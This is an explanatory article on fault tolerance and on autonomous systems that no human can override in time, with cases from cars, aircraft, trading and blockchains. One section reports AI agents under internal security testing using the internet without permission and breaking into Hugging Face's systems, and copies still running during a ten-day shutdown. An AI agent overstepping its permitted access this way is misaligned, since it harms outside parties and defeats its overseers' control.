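# Fault tolerance in autonomous systems that no human can override

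## Faults, failures and the people who supervise machines

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering acceptable service despite faults. Engineers build it into aircraft, trains, cars and power stations, mostly with spare parts, cross-checks and backups. In many automated systems, a person also provides part of the fault tolerance. A driver using cruise control or an operator in a control room acts as a supervisor, someone who watches the system in operation and has to act if it goes wrong. Much of the supervisor's value comes from the override, an intervention during operation that replaces or stops what the system is doing and that the system cannot reject.

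Some autonomous systems have no human override because nobody is there to use one, events move faster than a person can react, or the designers left the controls out. Such a system has to handle its faults without human help, and whoever approves it has to judge beforehand whether it can.

### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. These definitions grew out of committee work begun in 1980.

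A hairline crack in a soldered joint of a car's speed sensor is an example of a fault. While the joint still conducts, the crack has no effect and the fault is dormant. On a rough road, the joint briefly loses contact, so the sensor misses some wheel pulses and its internal count falls too low. The fault is now active and has produced an error. The sensor has failed once it reports 60 km/h to the rest of the car while the car is travelling at 100 km/h.

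The chain starts again in the cruise control that receives this number. The sensor's failure is an external fault for the cruise control, the 60 in its memory is an error, and the unwanted acceleration meant to restore its set speed is a failure. The same event is therefore a failure of the component and a fault in the larger system, so it always matters which system a sentence about "failure" refers to. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a compatible notion of error. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces it as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true one. In this car, the discrepancy is 40 km/h.

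Many errors never cause a failure. The cruise control may be off, so that nothing uses the wrong value, or the next good reading may overwrite it. The control unit may also compare the sensor's reading with those from the other wheels and discard the one that disagrees. Only the comparison is strictly fault tolerance, because the designers added the extra sensors to stop errors from causing failures. The other two are luck, though Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is hard to build a system without some such unintended redundancy.

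The cracked joint is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict when this particular joint will open, but the rate at which such joints open may well be predictable. IADC's *Random Failure*, a lexicon entry from the drilling industry, points out that a predictable rate makes probability calculations possible. Suppose each of two sensors fails in one hour out of 10,000, independently of the other. Both then fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which is 10,000 times less often than one sensor fails alone.

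Now suppose that the hardware is sound but the sensor's program has an error that makes its counter roll over to zero above 160 km/h. This is a systematic fault. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes the resulting failures as tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedure or the like. It adds that basic redundancy does not prevent them, since both copies would misbehave in the same way. Two such sensors roll over at the same moment, so comparing their readings does not reveal the fault. The multiplication in the last paragraph no longer applies because the sensors are not independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several redundant parts at once.

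Identical copies therefore protect well against cracked joints but poorly against a bad program. To tolerate a design fault that recurs whenever the same conditions do, Avižienis and colleagues require channels that do the same job with separate designs. They make an exception for elusive faults, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and which engineers often cannot reproduce. Most design faults that survive in large software are of this kind, and returning to an earlier saved state and trying again has worked well enough for them, even on identical channels.

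### What a system does after a fault

The term "fault-tolerant" does not specify how much of a system's service continues after a fault. The usual labels for this are fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-degraded and fail-operational, but writers on automated driving have used them loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found many publications that gave no definition and others that contradicted one another. For instance, some writers call a system fail-operational if it maintains only a core function until it reaches a safe stop, while others require it to keep operating as if no fault had occurred.

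Their own scheme starts from the safe state, a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults *f* they define a value *o(f)*. It is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ*(f)*, with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ expected of a fault-free system. The regimes follow:

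- Fail-operational: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ. The function continues at full performance.
- Fail-degraded: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ. The function continues, safely, at reduced performance. A combustion engine's limp-home mode is an example.
- Fail-safe: *o(f)* = 0. The system gives up its function and goes to a defined condition that is safe.
- Fail-unsafe: *o(f)* = −1. The system cannot maintain a safe state.

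Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a steering system under purely electronic control, in which two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack and their torques add up. Suppose the specification calls for up to 100 units of torque. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism puts it into a torque-free state. Motor A is fail-safe, but whether the steering is safe depends on motor B. If B can supply all 100 units alone, the steering is fail-operational, and the rest of the car can carry on as before. If B can supply only 60, and 60 are enough to steer the car safely, the steering is fail-degraded, and the car may have to slow down. If 60 are too few, the steering is fail-unsafe.

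The steering as a whole can be fail-safe in a parked car, where "off" is a safe state. At 100 km/h on a bend, a car that loses its steering leaves the road, so the steering has to keep working at least until the car has stopped. A car that is fail-safe as a whole, meaning that it pulls over and halts after a fault, therefore needs steering that is fail-degraded or better for that fault.

Stolte and colleagues deliberately left fail-silent off the list. They argue that the literature does not distinguish it sharply from fail-safe, and that a total absence of output is hard to imagine, since sudden silence from a device that normally transmits all the time is itself information. The term is still common, and it usually means that a failed component delivers no output. This can be an advantage for single components. For example, a speed sensor that goes silent is easier to deal with than one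 that keeps reporting 60 regardless of the actual speed. But a steering controller that goes silent in a moving car is harmless only if a second controller takes over.

These labels hold only for a stated combination of faults. Car makers regularly assume one fault at a time, and a system that is fail-operational under that assumption may be fail-unsafe when two faults coincide. One uncovered combination invalidates the label for the whole system. A set of *n* distinct faults has 2ⁿ subsets, so twenty faults have more than a million. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing all the combinations is "challenging to say the least", and that nobody has yet tried their scheme in the series development of a real product.

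### Where the person stands

A person can relate to an automated system in three ways. In the first, the person approves each action before the machine carries it out, so a bad proposal does harm only if the person approves it. In the second, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, so harm can occur between the machine's mistake and the person's reaction. In the third, the person is absent, or present but not involved in the operation.

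The best-known scale for such divisions of labour is for road vehicles. It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who performs the fallback, the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for.

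| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Drives in part, supervises |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Supervises, can intervene |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stays ready | Need not watch, must respond |
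| 4, high | System | System | System, within set limits | Absent from the task |
| 5, full | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive | Absent from the task |

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver watches the system and intervenes when needed. In SAE International's example, a driver notices that the adaptive cruise control is failing to keep its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. The same driver would probably catch the faulty speed sensor, because the car would speed up for no visible reason. Automotive engineers use the term "controllability" for the likelihood that the people involved can still avoid the harm.

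At Level 3, the user may look away but must respond to the system's prompts, and must also react without a prompt to evident failures such as a broken suspension part. A wrong number in a control unit is not evident. If the system does not detect it, the user learns of it only from what the car does next.

At Levels 4 and 5, anyone on board is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. The system performs the fallback itself and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. A passenger may ask to take over, but the system may delay the handover, for example in a tight curve or in a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 must disengage immediately on request.

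None of SAE International's levels of driving automation is defined by a human approving each action, because nobody could confirm every turn of the wheel at speed. At Level 4, however, a human sometimes approves a single action. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

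A level reflects what the manufacturer intends, and no test can establish it conclusively. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role of staying ready to take over. The numbers don't rank quality or safety, so Level 4 is not by definition better than Level 2.

### Autonomy, scope and certification

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for anything from a single independent decision to a whole driverless car. The word is hard to avoid outside road traffic. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them with no human supervising or controlling it from outside. Its levels of autonomy roughly follow SAE International's, but add a "low" level for straightforward tasks that a machine does entirely alone with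 nobody ready to take over.

They also separate the level of autonomy from its scope, which is how much the system can do by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids obstacles has less scope than one that also schedules its cleaning so as not to disturb the household. Widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because each added task may be one that the machine cannot yet do without help. Designers often limit the scope to reach a high level of autonomy.

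Driverless systems are older than the debate about them. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run for decades at what is now called Level 4 automation. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway as another early case and credits such systems with good safety records, in settings where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Those records are weak evidence of how safe a car would be in mixed traffic and heavy rain.

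Safety-critical systems usually have to be certified before they go into service. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, the rules and laws set by a recognised authority for safe design and operation. Standards, usually written by expert panels, give guidance on how to prove compliance. Fisher and colleagues stress that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. A speed sensor can meet every written requirement, yet its reading can still roll over at 160 km/h if the requirements never mention speeds that high. Avižienis and colleagues count such an omission as a fault in the specification and note that it may be discovered only after it has caused harm.

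With a driver in the seat, such an omission need not be fatal. As McDermid and colleagues observe, people are generally good at filling in what nobody spelled out. Building an autonomous system means passing those decisions to a machine that lacks a human understanding of its surroundings. Even an ordinary breakdown, such as a loss of propulsion or of the radio link, is harder to manage with nobody present. Avižienis and colleagues treat repair as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who do the repairing. A car and its attentive driver also form a larger system, which loses part of its fault tolerance when the driver is removed. The speed reading can still be wrong, and something else then has to notice the error, choose a response and carry it out in time.

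## What it means for a system to have no override

An override stops or replaces what a system is doing while it is running, and the system cannot block it. For example, a car's brake pedal overrides cruise control, which cannot block the pedal. People often use "human control" more broadly to include oversight of the design, repairs after an accident, and advice, none of which is an override.

Human oversight of a system's design comes too early to count as an override. People write the requirements for every automated system, test it and approve it, so if that counted, every system would have an override. Guillaume Soudain, a software expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, makes the same distinction in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, where he calls full oversight of the design phase mandatory even for systems that the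 agency classes as non-overridable.

A software repair comes too late to stop a failure that is already happening. On December 10, 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told US regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The regulators had been looking into cases in which its cars drove past stopped school buses. A recall can change what the cars do on later trips, but it can't protect a child who is crossing in front of one now.

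A person can advise an autonomous system as it operates without being able to override it. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, the car's system sent a prompt to a remote agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who answer the car's requests with information that its driving system can use or reject, so the agent influenced the car for the worse but could not compel it.

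### What an override needs in order to work

To override a system, someone has to detect that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose the right response, have the means and authority to carry it out, and finish in time. If any one of these is missing, the override fails, even if the system has a stop button.

Authority is easy to forget because drivers always have it. An operator in a chemical plant may see the pressure climbing and have the stop button within reach, yet need a manager's permission to press it, because a needless shutdown costs a day's production. The time spent reaching the manager then counts against the operator. The time condition is an inequality:

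detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

The right-hand side is the time from when the fault first affects what the system does to the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the harm. For a car, that moment comes well before the crash because the car needs distance to stop.

A car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, when its driving system fails to respond to a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. Under hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 27.8²/16 ≈ 48 metres to stop, so braking must begin within the first 52 metres, which the car covers in 1.86 seconds. If an attentive driver takes half a second to notice that the car is not slowing, half a second to decide, and half a second to move a foot and build up brake pressure, the total is 1.5 seconds and the car stops about 10 metres short of the lorry. If the driver is glancing at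 a phone and notices two seconds later, the total rises to 3.5 seconds and braking begins less than three metres from the lorry.

A system has no override if nobody can stop it in time to prevent a particular harm, so a careful safety analysis has to name the harm. The same autonomous car can have an override for one hazard and lack it for another. If a lorry is visible from far enough away, the driver can intervene in time. If it comes into view only 60 metres ahead, just over the crest of a hill, the driver has 0.4 seconds to intervene, which is too little however attentive they are.

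Distance also adds delay. Waymo gives a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for its US support centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo's staff do not drive its cars remotely, but if our driver sat in such a centre, the delay would count twice, once for the picture and once for the command. The total would be 1.8 seconds from a US centre, just within the 1.86 available, but 2.0 seconds from abroad, which is too long.

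A person cannot override an airbag during a crash because it deploys faster than anyone can react. The controller typically decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of first contact, and the bag is full within about 80. People need around 200 milliseconds to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. No training, alarm or better-placed switch can make them fast enough. Some cars have a key switch that turns off the passenger airbag for a child seat, but this is a setting rather than an override because the driver uses it before the trip.

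### Four ways to lack an override

Sometimes a system has no override because nobody is there to intervene. The Waymo car in Austin was empty, and in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. In such cases, an operator could at least try to restore an override by hiring people and giving them controls.

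Some systems, such as airbags, act too fast for a person to intervene. Adding staff would not help, so any correction has to come from another machine.

Sometimes a person may be present and have plenty of time to override a system, but its designers left out the controls or blocked them, usually because they feared misuse more than malfunction. A Level 4 car blocks override for a few seconds when it delays a handover in the middle of a tight curve. Some financial contracts that run as computer programs block it permanently, and their users value them because neither party can back out.

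Sometimes an override exists but people cannot use it in practice. The switch works and a trained person sits next to it, but that person does not know that anything is wrong, or cannot work out what, until it is too late. This is harder to spot in advance than a missing operator, because on paper every condition for an override seems to be met. It can happen even to someone who stays alert through long periods of monitoring.

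### Whether anyone can undo the act

Systems that are equally impossible to stop can still differ in what people can do afterwards. Nobody can put a fired airbag back, but a garage can fit a new one. The replacement doesn't help a driver who lost control when the old airbag fired without a crash.

A trading program that buys the wrong shares can sell them again, but this only partly undoes the purchase. The firm bears any difference in price, and everyone who traded at prices distorted by the mistake keeps the gain or loss.

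A blockchain contract is a program that moves digital money once certain conditions hold. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by common rules. Once the computers have recorded a transfer, neither the parties nor the programmer can reverse it unless the code provides for that. Unlike a permanent injury, however, the transfer can still be undone if enough of the people who run the computers agree to change the ledger.

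If people can undo an act, the time limit in the inequality is the point at which they no longer can, which may be days after the act. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for 24 hours gives its staff that long to catch a mistake that a computer made in a millisecond. Designers can therefore sometimes give a human time to intervene by delaying the effect of an action, but they cannot do this for an airbag, which is useless if it is late.

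### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override for the malfunction that caused two crashes. A Boeing program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so one false reading could set it off. Pilots could use two cockpit switches to cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and no software could prevent this.

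The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes, and its Democratic staff wrote the final report. By their account, MCAS first misfired on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the other two how to use the switches. They landed safely. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

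Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after takeoff. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew did use the switches, but then could not move the tail surface by hand and turned the power back on. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Pilots appeared to have enough time to respond. Boeing assumed they would react in about four seconds, CBS News reported from the committee's findings. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation as chairs of the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote that Boeing officials knew a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be "catastrophic". But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the malfunction in a simulator. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about this result. The assumption that pilots would respond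 quickly was also one reason the failure was placed in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

The FAA relied on the pilots again after the first crash. In AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), DeFazio describes an agency analysis that projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if the problem was not corrected. The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react within 10 seconds. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

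The pilots' main difficulty seems to have been understanding what was wrong. The false sensor reading set off several alerts at once, and the combination "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the right procedure, according to the NTSB, as quoted in Aerospace America. The NTSB also noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on how to consider several alerts together.

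The fair test of whether a system has an override is whether, before the accident, the people likely to be there could be expected to act in time with the information they would have. This avoids the hindsight of treating any failed rescue as proof that rescue was impossible. By this test, the 737 MAX had no dependable override, even though its switch worked. A single simulator run is weak evidence, but it suggested that pilots might not act in time, and there is no reason to think that ordinary crews are quicker than test pilots. The one crew known to have recovered had help from a third pilot, whom the design did not provide for.

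### Robotaxis with remote staff

Companies that run driverless cars differ in what they let remote staff do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers of seven US firms. Nearly all said their remote staff do not drive the vehicles, but Tesla allows its staff to do so at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Even Tesla's arrangement is not an override for a moving car. Tesla's reply to the senator says that remote driving can begin only when the car is stationary, and that staff answer queued help requests and cannot connect to cars at will. Waymo's reply mentions a tool that specially trained agents could use to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Waymo adds that requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. These tools are for stuck cars, and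 if a car is about to hit someone, its remote staff will probably learn of it afterwards. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braking from 17 mph struck a student, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reported that an agent in Michigan called the emergency number after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Markey's office says the Austin bus incident proves that remote staff "command significant power" over the cars, and it doubts the companies' assurances that the cars would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, but advice is still not an override. The agent's wrong answer was an external fault that the car did not tolerate. Remote staff can therefore introduce faults into a system, but they can't stop it when it produces faults of its own. How much the cars depend on remote staff is unknown because all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in.

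### Knight Capital and the DAO

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program that its staff could have disconnected at any time. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, attributes the fault to old code. Knight stopped using this code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that stopped the code from sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. When customers' orders reached that server, the old code started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

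From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which caused the old code to run there as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

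Knight's staff could have overridden the system, since 45 minutes is ample time to disconnect a computer. But for most of that time they did not understand the problem, and they had no rule to disconnect first and diagnose later. If the trades were evenly spaced, disconnecting after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of them. No person could have stopped any single trade, though, because they went through at almost 1,500 a second. A human can override such a program as a whole but not its individual acts, and even an ideal supervisor who needed one minute to act would have let some 89,000 trades through.

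The trades left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost more than $460 million getting out of them. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only a handful of stocks. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and other investors had bought and sold at those prices.

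The DAO is nearly the reverse case, in which nobody could stop an act but a majority later undid it. It was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and held about $150 million of investors' money in ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17, 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in its withdrawal code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The theft went on for hours in public view, and onlookers soon understood what was happening, but the program had no stop control.

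The fund's rules did, however, prevent the attacker from moving the ether onwards for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim their money. Most of the people running the network adopted it on July 20. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the theft was never reversed.

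The DAO belongs among the systems without override, even though the theft turned out to be reversible. Some would call the intervention a successful override because it came before the loss was permanent, and they see permanent loss as the real harm. But the transfers had ended 33 days earlier, and nobody had held the power to reverse them. The intervention depended on persuading a majority, who could have said no, so an engineer designing such a fund could not have counted on that majority as a safety feature.

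### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs that work on a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI was testing these internally for their computer security skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

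On July 19, a warning alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. Staff soon stopped the running tests, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. They found evidence of the link on July 20, a week after the main intrusion had ended, and OpenAI made it public on July 21.

OpenAI had the means and authority to stop its agents, and it used both quickly once it knew of a problem. The override was useless because detection came too late. Even if OpenAI had decided and acted instantly, the July 19 alert would have come six days too late for Hugging Face.

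A team at OpenAI had already noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. The company opened a security investigation on July 5, then resumed the tests. OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Either way, some employees had seen part of the problem but those in charge of the response did not grasp it, and an organisation in that state has not detected the problem in any useful sense.

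Containment also took ten days from the first alert. OpenAI blocked the test altogether on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29. When a system runs as many copies on many machines, the action time in the inequality includes the time it takes to find them all.

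## What a human supervisor adds to fault tolerance, and what one costs

A human supervisor is one more layer of protection for a machine, but of a different kind from spare sensors and backup computers. A person may still notice that something is wrong when a programming mistake causes two identical computers to fail. People can also improvise in situations that no engineer foresaw. But they get bored, lose skills they do not use, and sometimes intervene when the machine is working correctly.

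### A formula for the remaining risk

Let λ be the rate at which the machine produces hazardous failures, meaning those that will cause harm unless somebody steps in. Let *r* be the share of these failures from which the supervisor recovers, and μ the rate at which the supervisor causes harm by intervening wrongly. The rate of harm that remains is then

residual rate = λ(1 − *r*) + μ

Suppose the machine has one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour). If the supervisor recovers from 99 per cent of these failures (*r* = 0.99) and never intervenes wrongly (μ = 0), the residual rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident in 10 million hours, which makes the system 100 times safer. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA also assumed an *r* of 0.99 for the aircraft's crews.

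This calculation treats all failures as equally easy to recover from. Suppose instead that *r* is 0.99 for nine-tenths of the failures but only 0.5 for the hardest tenth. The residual rate becomes

10⁻⁵ × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 5.9 × 10⁻⁷

This is about six times the earlier figure, although the average *r* fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. The hardest tenth of the failures now causes 85 per cent of the accidents. An engineer who measured *r* in a simulator using only the easier failures would miss most of the risk.

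Some failures are likely to be hard for both the machine and its human supervisor. Fog that blinds a car's camera also blinds its driver, and a faulty sensor can mislead both the software and the pilots who read its output on their displays. These are common-cause failures. Multiplying λ by (1 − *r*) is only safe if *r* is averaged over the failures that actually occur, including these.

*r* may also depend on λ. A supervisor who sees a failure every week stays alert and practiced, but one who sees a single failure in a career probably does not. If engineers reduce λ tenfold to 10⁻⁶ and the rarity of failures lowers *r* from 0.99 to 0.9, the residual rate is still 10⁻⁷. The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a decline in *r* can offset some of the benefit of a more reliable machine.

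The formula also shows when removing the person lowers the risk. Without a supervisor the rate of harm is simply λ, so removal helps if λ < λ(1 − *r*) + μ, which simplifies to

μ > *r*λ

Removing the supervisor makes the system safer only if they cause more harm than they prevent. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and an average *r* of 0.94, that would take a harmful intervention about every 106,000 hours. With λ = 10⁻⁸, one in 106 million hours is enough. The case for removing people therefore gets stronger as machines improve, even if people get no worse, because the residual rate of a supervised system can't fall below μ.

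Designers who remove the supervisor usually build a new machine too, with its own failure rate λ′. The change is an improvement if λ′ < λ(1 − *r*) + μ. In the example with the hard tenth, the new machine has to fail less than once in 1.7 million hours, which makes it 17 times as reliable as the old one. It also has to handle the problems that the old supervisor caught too early for anyone to count as failures.

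### How often airline crews rescue their aircraft

Airlines have the best data on *r*, but even these data fall short of a measurement. The 2013 report on cockpit automation by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group drew on audits in which trained observers sat in on 9,155 normal flights around the world. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of the flights. Presumably, nearly all of the flights with malfunctions landed without anyone outside the airline hearing about the problem.

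The group also studied 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which were events serious enough for a formal investigation but not counted as accidents. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the incidents and in four of the accidents (15 per cent). This fits the idea that crews are good at handling malfunctions, because a malfunction that the crew contains ends up among the incidents. However, the numbers are small, and the group chose only events involving control of the flight path. It warns that its percentages do not describe accidents in general.

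The 20 per cent figure covers malfunctions that observers classed as "threats", meaning anything that can make a flight more complicated and potentially reduce its safety margins. Most such malfunctions would have harmed nobody even if the crew had ignored them, so the figure is not an estimate of λ. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) describe the same malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention", which is a stronger claim than the category supports.

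Their main argument, which does not depend on that figure, is that accident files contain only the cases in which the crew did not save the flight. Analysts often attribute up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents to human error, and some people conclude that flying would be safer without pilots. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of Uber, which named pilot error as a leading cause of fatalities when planning its air taxis and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Suppose crews recover from 990 of 1,000 hazardous failures, and investigators blame them for eight of the ten resulting accidents. The share of human error is then 80 per cent, and *r* is 0.99. Removing the crews would prevent eight accidents at most and allow 990 new ones.

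To find some of the successes missing from incident reports, the NASA team interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers and searched flight recordings. The recordings showed crews resetting their speed or slowing their descent well before landing, which kept them from being too fast at 1,000 feet. These flights had no incident to report, and pilots and controllers told the team that they saw such adjustments as part of the job and hardly worth reporting. The team was looking for methods, though, and did not produce a rescue rate.

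Such adjustments are common. The observers on the 9,155 flights found that only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of safety specialists' own solutions would work without the human variability they often try to suppress. A failure rate measured with people on board leaves out the hazards those people avoided, so the same machine could have a higher λ without them.

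Crews matter most when the designers did not foresee the failure. The working group points to a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005, on which a software anomaly let the flight computer and the autopilot use data from a sensor that the system had already identified as faulty. The manuals gave the crew no specific guidance. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow. No crew had faced this before, but the pilots kept the aircraft under control and it hit the ground with its wings level. No checklist covered either situation, and an automatic backup could have handled them only if its designers had anticipated them.

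Engineers design aircraft knowing that pilots will catch some errors. The working group says that regulators may accept less reliable equipment for some operations if they can assume that pilots will compensate for it. For example, some holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, and pilots have to check the one they select. λ is therefore high partly because *r* is high, so today's λ is a poor guide to how an aircraft designed to fly without a crew would perform.

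### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched down on its own. The plane had three units that measured quantities such as airspeed and the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. For this angle, the flight control computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value deviated from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), this protection failed because unit 1 began to send short spikes of false data, and the software could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers responded to the false angle by commanding a dive.

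The captain pulled back on his sidestick. According to an interim ATSB report, he said that this seemed to have no effect at first, but that the aircraft then responded. It had dropped 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently, and again did not respond to him at first. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many when the first dive threw them against the ceiling.

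The captain, Kevin Sullivan, later told AIN (2017) that in those moments he was "basically a passenger". The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate, but considered it very unlikely that this design flaw could have led to anything worse than what happened. Flight 72 is therefore weak evidence that a pilot saved 315 lives, although AIN presented Sullivan's experience as the only thing that kept the flight from crashing into the ocean. The first dive command lasted less than two seconds, which was too little time for anyone on board to prevent the injuries it caused.

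The crew's actions afterwards are better evidence of what supervisors add. They did not know why the aircraft had dived. False stall warnings kept sounding, fault messages appeared faster than the crew could clear them, and the captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating. He switched to the standby instruments and the first officer's display and flew the rest of the way by hand. Because the crew could not rule out another dive, they told everyone to stay seated and landed at the nearest suitable airport, about 50 minutes after the first dive. The computers had no function for determining that they had become untrustworthy and that the flight should end early.

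### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what tends to happen to people whose job is to wait for a machine to fail. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

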